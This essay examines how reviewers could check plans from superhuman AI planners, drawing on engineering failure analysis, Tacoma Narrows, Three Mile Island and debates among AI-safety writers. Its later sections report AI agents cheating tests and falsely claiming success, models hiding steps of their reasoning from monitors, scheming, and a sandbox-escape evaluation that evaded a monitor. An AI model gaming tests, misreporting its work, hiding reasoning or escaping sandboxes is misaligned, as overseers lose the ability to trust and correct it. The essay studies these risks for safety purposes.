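# Reviewing plans from superhuman AI planners when no past failure resembles them

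## What design reviewers take from past failures

In a design review, people who did not draw up a plan examine it for ways it could fail, before anyone builds it or carries it out and while it is still cheap to change. Engineers review bridges, chemical plants and spacecraft this way, and governments review large public projects. Reviewers calculate, simulate and test, but they also rely heavily on what went wrong before. A *precedent* is a past design, plan or accident similar enough to the plan under review to show how it might fail. A *failure catalogue* is an organised record of the known ways in which things of a given kind have failed, and a *reference class* is a set of past cases whose results are used to predict the result of a new one.

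A *superhuman planner* is an AI system that makes better plans in some field than the best human experts. It might propose an *unprecedented plan*, one with parts, a combination of parts, a scale or operating conditions that nobody has tried. Reviewers could then learn much less from past failures about how the plan might fail, and people disagree about whether other methods could make up for that. The disagreement is mostly about how novel such plans would be and how much reviewers miss when a design is new. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from plans that people made.

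### Lists, guidewords and codes

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the clearest example of a review that relies on precedent. An analyst lists the ways each item in a design can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) describes the full process. The analyst defines the system and what counts as a failure, draws block diagrams of how the items depend on one another, and lists the failure modes. Each mode gets a severity category, from I (possible death or loss of the weapon system) to IV (an unscheduled repair). The analyst then records how an operator would notice the failure and what design change would remove it.

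The analysis depends on the list of failure modes, which comes from experience. The Department of Defense prefers test data on the same equipment under identical conditions of use. If there is none, the analyst uses a reliability handbook or operating experience with similar items in similar use. To catch modes these sources miss, the analyst also checks every item against a short list of typical troubles, such as starting too early, failing to start on time, working intermittently, failing to stop, or delivering a weak output. The last entry on the checklist is "other unique failure conditions", which the analyst has to identify without guidance.

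*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review written for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, reports that analysts know the failure modes of hardware quite well from operating records and manufacturers' instructions. The failure modes of software components are generally unknown, so analysts rely on the judgement of software experts instead.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from a grid of questions instead of a list of known failures. A team divides the plant into sections and pairs guidewords with physical parameters for each one. The common guidewords are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*; the parameters include flow, pressure, temperature, level, time and composition. Pairing *reverse* with *flow*, for example, gives backflow. The team asks what could cause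 it, what would follow, and whether existing safeguards are enough. These seven guidewords and six parameters make 42 pairs for every section, though some are meaningless, and Teikari notes that a full study can take weeks.

The grid would work just as well on a kind of plant that nobody has ever built, but to answer its questions, someone in the room has to know, for example, that closing a certain type of valve quickly can burst a certain type of pipe. *SWIFT*, the British Ministry of Defence's guide to a faster what-if version of the same exercise, describes this dependence on knowledge. The leader compiles a checklist from accident reports, legislation, standards and older checklists. Beyond that, the method relies exclusively on what the participants know, and if they fail to ask an important question, the analysis will probably miss the weakness.

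Building and safety codes hold precedent in a more compressed form. They set requirements that a design must meet, many of which exist because something once fell down or caught fire. The 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows roughly how such a rule originates. According to WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the state transport department's account, investigators found that the bridge was excessively flexible and that the forces of wind on it were little understood. They concluded that engineers should test models of such bridges in wind tunnels. A designer who follows such a rule benefits from what was learned from the accident without having heard of it, but may also not know when the rule has stopped applying.

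### Forecasting from a reference class

FMEA, HAZOP and codes all deal with particular failures. A reviewer who uses reference class forecasting instead sets aside the plan's details and asks how similar projects turned out. British transport planners have used this method since the Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), and the department's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) still recommends it for correcting cost estimates.

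The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) gives a percentage to add to a project's estimated cost at each stage of planning. For rail it is 56 percent when the project is first defined, 33 percent when the promoters have chosen among options, and 30 percent once the design is developed. (For roads it is 46, 23 and 20 percent.) If a railway's promoters first estimate a construction cost of £500 million, before any allowance for risk, the economic case uses £780 million. If their estimate stays the same, the corrected figure falls to £665 million at the second stage and £650 million at the third.

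The percentages come from finished projects. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) draws on 355 rail projects and measures each overrun as actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus one. Counted from the final business case, the median overrun was 19 percent and the mean 30 percent, and one project in five ran over by more than 60 percent. For the £500 million railway, that means a median cost of £595 million and about a one in five chance of exceeding £800 million. The choice of projects affects the median a good deal. In 2004, with 46 rail projects, the correction at the median was 40 percent, about twice the 2020 figure, while the correction at the 80th percentile was 57 percent and has hardly changed.

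The Department for Transport describes the correction as an allowance, on average, for the "unknown unknowns" that an item-by-item risk assessment cannot capture, so nobody has to predict what will go wrong with the railway. Reference class forecasting is therefore the only one of these tools that covers failures nobody has thought of, but it does so only if the new project is similar to the past ones. According to the 2020 update, the method outperforms its rivals only if the projects are similar, large enough and numerous enough. The 2024 guidance allows a larger correction than the published one for schemes that are "particularly novel", but it doesn't give a figure, and it is hard to see how one could be derived.

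### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

Suppose a colleague tells the reviewer of a pumping scheme that the water main will burst if pump 3 stops while valve 7 is closing. The reviewer can simulate that one case or try it on a test rig, even if they may not have been able to think of it themselves. If the pressure exceeds what the pipe can bear, the scheme has a flaw. Certifying that the scheme has no serious flaw takes much more work, because the reviewer has to account for every case, including those nobody has mentioned.

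A design with 200 components, each of which can fail in five ways, has 1,000 single failures, which a patient team can go through. It also has 497,500 pairs of failures in different components and about 164 million triples, even before accounting for timing, weather or what the operators are doing. This is one reason analysts following the 1980 FMEA procedure treat each failure as the only one in the system, with exceptions such as a first failure that would go undetected. The rule keeps the work manageable but leaves most combinations unexamined.

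Precedent narrows the search for possible failures. If a thousand pumping schemes have run for decades and nearly all their serious accidents came from a few dozen combinations, reviewers can focus on those. According to the Ministry of Defence, one advantage of its what-if method is that a team can skip long discussion of areas where the hazards are well understood or where earlier analysis found none.

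Reviewers also use past failures to judge how far to trust a review that finds nothing. Suppose three schemes in ten contain a serious flaw, and a review catches such a flaw nine times in ten. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is 0.03/0.73, or about 4 percent. If the review catches only three flaws in ten, the chance is 0.21/0.91, or 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but for familiar kinds of design people can estimate the real ones from what earlier reviews missed. For an unprecedented plan the catch rate is uncertain, so after a review that finds nothing, the chance of a remaining flaw could be 4 percent or 23 percent. It is also hard to check the search afterwards. The Ministry of Defence warns that a what-if analysis has no formal structure against which to audit it for oversights.

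### Failures between the parts, and failures in the doing

Teikari works through a small example in which two pumps must keep a tank supplied for four hours. Either pump can do the job alone, so the supply fails only if both pumps fail. Each pump has four basic ways to fail, so there are sixteen minimal combinations that stop the supply, each made up of one failure from each pump. If every basic failure has a one percent chance and all are independent, a single pump fails about 3.9 percent of the time and both fail about 0.16 percent of the time.

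Much of the second pump's value depends on the two pumps failing independently. Suppose one of the four failures is a loss of power, and both pumps draw on the same supply, so a power cut always stops both. The spare pump still guards against the other three failures, but the tank now runs short about 1.1 percent of the time, mostly because of power cuts. An analyst who doesn't think to add the power cut to the diagram will produce a figure about seven times too low, even if every entry on the component sheet is correct.

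An *interaction failure* arises from the way parts affect one another, whether one or more parts broke first or every part is working as designed. An *execution failure* is not visible in the plan as written and appears only when people carry the plan out. A failure can be either kind or both. For example, two pumps on one power cable interact in a way that anyone can see on the drawing, while a crew that fits a valve the wrong way round causes an execution failure in a single part. Reviewers are most troubled by failures of both kinds, in which the parts affect one another in a way that the drawings do not show.

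Both of NASA's Space Shuttle losses involved one part damaging another that it was never designed to act on. In Challenger, hot gas escaping past a rubber seal in a booster struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In Columbia, insulating foam came off the external tank and punctured the leading edge of the wing. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that standard risk models handle component failures that spread along the connections engineers intended, but do badly with complex interactions that have little to do with those connections. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss these interactions too. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal them, but cost too much to run often enough to show that a failure is rare. Engineers have since devised analyses that do not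 begin from broken parts, notably systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which derives hazards from a model of who or what controls what.

### Four ways to lack precedent

"Unprecedented" covers several different situations, and they take different things away from the reviewer.

Reviewers have no operating history from which to fill in a new part's failure modes, and the same is true of Teikari's software components. But the gap is easy to see with a new part, because its row of the worksheet stays empty until somebody tests it.

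When a design combines known parts in a new way, a reviewer can fill in every row of the FMEA from good data and still know nothing about how the parts affect each other, because no one has run them together.

A new scale is also dangerous because the old calculations still give answers. In American Scientist, the engineer Henry Petroski described Paul Sibly's 1977 doctoral research on failures "due to the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations". Sibly considered four types of large metal bridge, each of which ended in a collapse.

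New operating conditions can make failure data unreliable even for a part that has not changed. Teikari gives the example of a valve that only has to stay open, which probably has a completely different chance of failing from a valve of the same model that must repeatedly open and close. Another example is the seal in Challenger's booster, since engineers knew before the accident that such seals could fail at low temperatures.

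Real plans usually mix these, and hardly any plan is new in every respect. So the reviewer has to decide which past cases still apply, and to which features of the plan. People have badly misjudged this for plans far less novel than those a superhuman planner might produce.

### Tacoma Narrows

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, drew up the first plan for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a cautious design with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. It would have cost $11 million, more than the state could pay. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* recounts that the federal agency that was to fund the bridge insisted on a cheaper design from Leon Moisseiff, a leading specialist in suspension bridges. His version cost $6.4 million. According to STRUCTURE magazine, it relied on deflection theory, a method of calculation that accounts for how a suspension bridge's dead weight resists bending, so that the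 deck itself needs less stiffening.

Moisseiff used plate girders 8 feet deep instead of the trusses. The main span was 2,800 feet and the cables were 39 feet apart, so the deck's depth was 1/350 of its span and its width 1/72. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports that no earlier bridge had been so narrow for its length.

Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938 and recognized its novelty. In their report, quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*, they wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and expressed full confidence in Moisseiff. They noted that the ratio of span to width was "without precedent" and might seem excessive to people inexperienced in suspension bridges, but advised that it "should give no concern" because of the development of deflection theory.

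The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940 and stood for four months. Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour, but that figure concerned only the force of a steady wind. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* records that on the morning of 7 November the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour, and the deck moved up and down in waves, 38 times a minute, before it broke up and fell. The theory the reviewers trusted did not cover how wind could set a light, flexible deck in motion.

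Past failures did include a relevant warning for the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In 1854 wind destroyed the suspension bridge at Wheeling, West Virginia, then the longest in the world, and the University of Houston account of Tacoma Narrows describes this as the same kind of aerodynamic failure. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied such collapses and used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and extra cables to limit the motion. According to American Scientist, later designers dropped the extra cables and then the trusses because the lessons of the nineteenth-century failures had been forgotten. Petroski, in an article for NASA (2013), found it ironic that Roebling had designed so much of the Brooklyn Bridge in response to old failures, while the engineers who came after him copied it as a success.

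The most useful lesson for design reviewers seems to be that a series of bridges that stayed up shows they were stiff enough, but not how much stiffness the next designer can remove, unless somebody remembers what the stiffness was for. Benjamin and colleagues find the same habit of relying on past success at NASA, where people knew about both the cold seals and the loose foam before the accidents but underrated them, largely out of confidence from earlier successful flights. The 1938 reviewers noted the design's novelty in writing, but dismissed it because they relied on a theory that had worked well for the problems engineers had used it to solve so far.

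### A water network as a battery

Suppose a regional water company with 60 pumping stations and a set of hilltop reservoirs asks a superhuman planner to cut its energy bill. The planner proposes to run the whole network as electricity storage. The stations would pump hard when wind and solar power are plentiful and stop when power is short. When it is shortest, some of the water would run back down through turbines. One control system would direct all of this and revise the schedule every five minutes.

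The example uses ordinary physics and familiar parts. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes 0.27 kilowatt-hours, leaving losses aside, so 400,000 cubic metres of usable reservoir capacity at that height would store about 109 megawatt-hours. Engineers have long experience with pumps, valves, reservoirs, turbines and control software. Water companies already shift some pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, and pumped-storage power stations routinely move water up and down hills. The example assumes that nobody has run a region's drinking water this way, so the combination is new at this scale, as are the operating conditions for many of the pumps.

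A reviewer could start on this plan immediately. FMEA would produce a decent worksheet for each station, but pumps that used to start twice a day might now start thirty times, and the recorded failure rates come from the old pattern of use. A HAZOP team would get to "reverse flow" within an hour. Someone might also notice that two stations that back each other up are now controlled by the same signal, so a shortage on the electricity grid stops both at once even though nothing has broken. That flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but the reviewer still can't tell how many others like it remain.

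There is no obvious reference class for the cost. For a project of mixed type, the Department for Transport advises splitting it into parts, correcting each part at its own rate and adding up the results. For the water network, that would give a fair allowance for the pumps, the turbines and the software, but no allowance for how they affect one another.

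## The view that people cannot vouch for a superhuman plan

A plan that no human expert could have made may depend on facts that no human reviewer knows. Some writers on AI conclude that people could never certify such a plan by examining it, however long they took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

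### Consequences that nobody can trace

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that is better than people in some field will consider options they would never think of, so they cannot go through the possibilities it examined. People also understand only part of the world in which the plan takes effect, so they can't be sure from reading it that the results will be good. And if people could not have made the plan themselves, it must depend on knowledge they lack, if only that these particular steps lead to the desired result. Without that knowledge, reviewers can't rely on their own picture of the world to predict what else the steps will do.

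Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in the relevant field. He compares people reviewing a superhuman plan to someone in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know.

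Yudkowsky is mostly thinking of an AI that may be trying to deceive its reviewers, and of tasks so drastic that a mistake would leave nobody alive to try again. His point about a half-understood world doesn't depend on either assumption, and applies just as well to an honest planner cutting a water company's energy bill. The argument from missing knowledge is weaker, because a planner can explain its plan, and many people can follow a proof they could never have found. But it is less clear how a reviewer would notice what the explanation leaves out.

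### Not knowing what to ask

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) looks for cases where this process does not work. In one of them, someone asks a future language model for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the builder shares it online. But the generator can easily be turned into a bomb, and the builder would have learned this from the model if they had thought to ask. Testing whether the generator produced power would not have revealed the problem.

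Wentworth argues against the remedy of having the AI suggest the questions as well. He imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, even if the two debate in front of him, and to test the claim he would have to mix explosives in his own backyard. So even after somebody names a flaw, a reviewer can easily confirm it only if he already has the relevant theory. Reviewers can simulate a burst water main because engineers have already built the physics of water pressure into the software.

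### The air-conditioner test

Wentworth also introduced a real example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). The top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon was a portable machine with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. It blew hot air out of the window through a single hose. On a hot day, warm outdoor air then leaked into the house to replace it. A second hose, drawing in outside air to carry the heat away, would avoid this and cost about $20 on a machine priced at $300 to $500. Only 4 of the 104 reviewers gave the machine one star, and Wentworth found none who mentioned the leak.

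Professional testers had trouble with it too. The Wirecutter, a product-review site, had tested one machine with one hose and with two and found little difference, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the unit. The US Department of Energy's efficiency rating does count the leak, but 80 percent of the rating's weight falls on conditions in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the room, where the leak hardly matters. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Wentworth was exaggerating. He estimated that using one hose made the machine 25 to 30 percent less efficient, but that buyers overrated it by only about 10 percent because they mostly care about the room they are sitting in.

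Wentworth published his predictions in *Preregistration* (2022) before testing this on his own machine. He planned to attach a second, cardboard hose, run the machine in a bedroom of about 250 square feet, and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90 percent confident that this gap would be at least 50 percent larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33 to 43 percent.

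Both were wrong by the measure they had agreed on. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), the gap with the fan on low was 20.6°F with one hose and 22.7°F with two, an increase of 10 percent. On high it was 18.7°F and 22.2°F, an increase of 19 percent. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so most of the gap had nothing to do with air conditioning. Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures with those from the run with the machine off. With the fan on high, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is about double. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance. Subtracting 13.1°F from each of the other gaps gives a smaller benefit, 28 percent on low and 63 percent on high. (The two methods differ because the outdoor air was cooler during the run with the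 machine off.)

The second hose helped, though it isn't clear by how much. The case is mixed evidence about reviewers. Buyers missed a basic flaw, but specialists knew about it. Manufacturers and electricity companies had argued over the leak while the Department of Energy was writing its rating rules, and shops already sold machines with two hoses. Wentworth admits that he cherry-picked the example. His test may be more worrying for someone reviewing a plan, because he knew exactly which flaw he was looking for and still chose a measurement that mostly failed to capture it.

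### Errors that survive review

The most detailed recent version of the argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a proposal to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument doesn't depend on the planner being deceptive.

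Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and whose results people judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what can be inferred about a large, dangerous model from a test on a small, harmless one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties overlap. Human researchers make mistakes at both, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch.

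One reason is that developers train the agents on human approval, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. As an invented example, suppose that of a planner's first 100 plans, 20 have a crude flaw, which reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 5 have a subtle flaw, which they catch one time in ten. The review catches 74 percent of the flawed plans. Now suppose that training leads the planner to produce plans in the same mix as those that passed. After two rounds, only about 5 percent of its plans are flawed, down from 25 percent, but the same review catches just 14 percent of them, because nearly all the remaining flaws are subtle. The plans in this example do get much safer, but anyone who still relies on the original 74 percent will put far too much trust in a review that finds nothing.

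AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file named "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell what is going on. This mistake is easy to correct once someone has seen it. Some arguments may rest on concepts so unfamiliar that people cannot follow them, and so have no way to find the error. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

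The last difficulty is correlated evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that a new AI system is safe, but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger, and the chances were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that hides the danger from all of them, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 percent. This is a *shared blind spot*, a flaw that several reviewers all miss for the same reason. An overall assessment that treated the papers as independent would be badly overconfident, even if every paper were sound on its own terms.

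Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that AI agents already produce false successes. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of samples that it had finished the task. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. So the evidence supports the claim that these errors are common, but it is a prediction that they will become very hard to find.

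### What carries over to other plans

The argument is about alignment research, and some parts of it apply better than others to plans for water networks or railways. The point about unfamiliar mistakes applies almost unchanged. A failure catalogue mostly records human designers' mistakes, so it would be a poorer guide to an AI's mistakes, even in a plan for an ordinary pumping station.

Whether training hides the flaws in a planner's plans depends on how developers score those plans. Scoring them by how things turned out also corrects some errors that reviewers missed, while scoring them by what experts thought of the proposal leads to the problem described above. A plan that takes ten years to carry out gives very little feedback about outcomes, so developers would probably rely heavily on expert opinion.

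Correlated evidence is a danger when the same AI draws up the plan, builds the simulator and runs the tests. In the water-storage example, the plan would pass a thousand runs of a simulator that ignores how one station's pressure changes affect its neighbours. Those passes would look like overwhelming evidence, but none of them would test the missing effect.

The lack of safe feedback carries over least to reviewing plans. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable AI is scheming, and they can't safely find out by giving it the chance to do harm. A burst water main, by contrast, is easy to see, and the company can repair it and change the plan. Most plans are more like the one for the water network in this respect, although some would do irreversible damage.

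### Whether checking a plan is easier than making one

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues from experience in research and development, where he thinks verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. For example, recognising a good computer-science paper is easier than writing one, and checking that a computer chip works is much easier than building it.

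Wentworth thinks he and Christiano disagree mainly about whether people can reliably judge work they delegate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find defects that would have been well worth paying to fix. He missed them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for. He expects people who hand alignment work over to AI to get bad work for the same reason.

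He defends this in the comments with the example of an app developer who pays a contractor for a large piece of code. In principle, software can prove that the code does what the developer wants, but the developer must first specify this precisely in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter adds that people who make something can stick to methods they understand, while a checker has to review whatever they are given. A third replies that a good reviewer who can't follow something will ask for a simpler version, so the dangerous flaws are in work the reviewer wrongly believes they have understood. This commenter expects such flaws to be rare.

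Christiano seems to be right about most everyday cases, but the chip example doesn't fit plan review well. Checking a chip is easy largely because one can switch it on, whereas a plan's reviewer has to decide before any failures in execution can appear. Someone who can check better work than they can produce might also still be unable to check work far beyond their own ability, and neither Christiano nor Wentworth measures how far beyond it people can check.

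### Keeping each step small

Another reply is to accept that reviewers will miss things and to keep each increase in AI ability modest. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. He sees no reason developers must jump from weak systems to very strong ones, when they could keep training and checking as ability gradually rises. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument. He accepts that at some point, safety methods that worked on AIs that couldn't take over must also work on AIs that could. But he considers that gap much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025, and superintelligence.

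Whether the steps can stay small depends partly on how AI develops. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces several of their disputes to whether progress will be smooth, as Christiano expects, or come in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expects. Bowkis and colleagues raise a different problem. In the scheme they describe, each generation of AI helps to vouch for the next, so that the gap is always small. But an unnoticed error at one stage could lead people to deploy an unsafe system, which would then help to assess its successor.

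With plans, people have more control over the size of the steps. The water company could try the new schedule at 6 of its 60 stations, then at 30, and then everywhere. This would probably expose most faults within a single station, but it would be less effective at exposing failures caused by interactions between stations. Six stations form 15 pairs and sixty form 1,770, so a trial at a tenth of the stations covers less than 1 percent of the pairs. Going from 30 stations to 60 introduces three-quarters of all the pairs. Many pairs will behave alike, so the real coverage is better than these figures suggest, but the last step is still much larger than the doubling in stations implies.

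### A proof, a bridge and an economic policy

A mathematical proof is the best case for Christiano. Finding one can take years, but if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and nobody needs to understand the idea behind it. Checking by eye is less safe. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. With a computer check, the reviewer mainly has to confirm that the statement proved is the one they wanted. This is a large task for a physical plan. A planner could prove that pressure in the water network never exceeds the limit, but the proof would be about a mathematical model of the pipes, and the real pipes might differ from it.

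Bridges fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky treats double-checking an ordinary bridge as a standard of care that AI developers don't come close to meeting. Engineers know which loads to calculate for an ordinary bridge, and checking the calculation takes less work than producing the design. The Tacoma Narrows design was not ordinary. Verification was possible and fairly cheap, since a wind-tunnel test might have revealed the problem before construction, but the reviewers didn't know they needed it. Building a series of bridges, each slightly narrower than the last, might also have shown decks starting to move in the wind before one fell, provided somebody was watching for it.

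Both replies are weakest for economic policy. If a planner proposes a new system of taxes and benefits, experts who read it may disagree, and no test rig can show who is right. A trial in one town could show how people there respond, but not what happens to wages and prices when the whole country changes at once. Even years later it may be hard to tell whether the policy worked, because so much else will have changed.

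The closest historical case in this literature is leaded petrol, which Wentworth describes as a real solution to a real problem, since engines ran more smoothly on it. The harm took a long time to appear, and no laboratory test of the fuel could have shown it. A sufficient test would have needed to run for decades on a large scale, and the public's use of the fuel was in effect that test. Introducing the fuel one city at a time would have limited the damage only if each step had lasted long enough for the harm to show and someone had been looking for it.

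### Reading the planner's reasons

Reviewers who can't trace a plan's consequences could still read why the planner chose it. AI models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the water example, a reviewer might find a passage where the planner noted that one grid signal would stop two stations that back each other up, and judged this acceptable. That would point the reviewer to a flaw they might never have thought of.

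This source of information is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

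According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best of the earlier models AISI tested had managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Planning a regional water network would take a person far longer than 40 minutes, so an AI planner would probably still have to write down much of its reasoning. But it could easily make a single judgement, such as deciding that two stations can safely share a signal, without writing it down.

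AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning, so it was in roughly the position of a reviewer who has a plan but not the reasons for it. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of its runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

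Researchers can also look inside the model, an approach known as interpretability, instead of relying on what it writes. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, but agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it.

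Even a complete and honest record of the planner's reasoning would cover only what the planner considered. If it never considered how pressure changes at one station affect the next, the record would contain nothing about this. At best, it would contain the false assumption that the stations are independent, stated as if it were obvious, and the reviewer would have to recognise it as false without a past failure to prompt them.

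## Normal accident theory and the claim that interaction failures cannot be foreseen

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that human engineers are bound to miss some interactions in certain systems, such as how one pumping station affects the next, including in systems they designed themselves and have run for years. If he is right, losing the record of past failures matters less than it seems, because the record never covered the most surprising accidents.

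### Perrow's two kinds of accident

Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarises his theory. Anything in a system can fail, including the design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies. In what Perrow calls a component failure accident, one thing fails and causes whatever depends on it to fail, in a way that engineers can follow. In a system accident, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated, defeating the safeguards and mystifying the operators. He also calls these normal accidents, meaning that they are unavoidable in some systems, though rare. He considers component failure accidents far more common, and preventable.

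Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, Perrow's term for how much a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden sequences. Such interactions tend to happen when parts sit close together, when several depend on the same supply, or when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more interactively complex than an assembly line, where a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow calls systems like the assembly line linear.

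The other property is *tight coupling*, which means the system has so little slack that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Its steps can't wait or change order, and the only backups are those the designers built in. A university is loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow places technologies on a grid according to these two properties. Some of his examples are:

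| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects system accidents mainly in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. A dam can fail disastrously, but people can understand why it failed. If a complex, tightly coupled system could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow thinks its owners should abandon it, shrink it, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

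The plan to use a water network as a battery would move the network towards that corner. Sixty stations would depend on one control system and one signal from the electricity grid, which adds complexity. The plan would also store energy in the reservoirs' spare capacity, the slack that now gives operators hours to deal with a fault.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In this type of plant, high-pressure water carries heat from the reactor core to a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbine.

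1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, moisture leaking from a blocked water filter interrupted the flow of water in the second loop.
2. Backup pumps should have replaced it, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed, perhaps during a test two days earlier. A tag hanging on the control panel hid one of the lights that would have revealed this.
3. The reactor overheated, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open, as Rosztoczy, in *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*, describes. Cooling water began to escape from around the core.
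4. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year before.
5. Emergency pumps forced more water in. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor. Their training had taught them not to let it fill up, so they cut back the emergency water, even though the core was losing water.
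6. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the operators shut a second valve to stop the leak. More than half of the core melted, but the plant did not release a catastrophic amount of radiation.

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had happened by itself.

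Perrow's own evidence makes it hard to say that nobody could have foreseen the accident. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a memo by Caryle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company considering buying a similar reactor. Michelson explained how the level in the pressuriser could rise while the core lost pressure, and how operators might then cut back the emergency water and damage the core. The nuclear regulator had his memo in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

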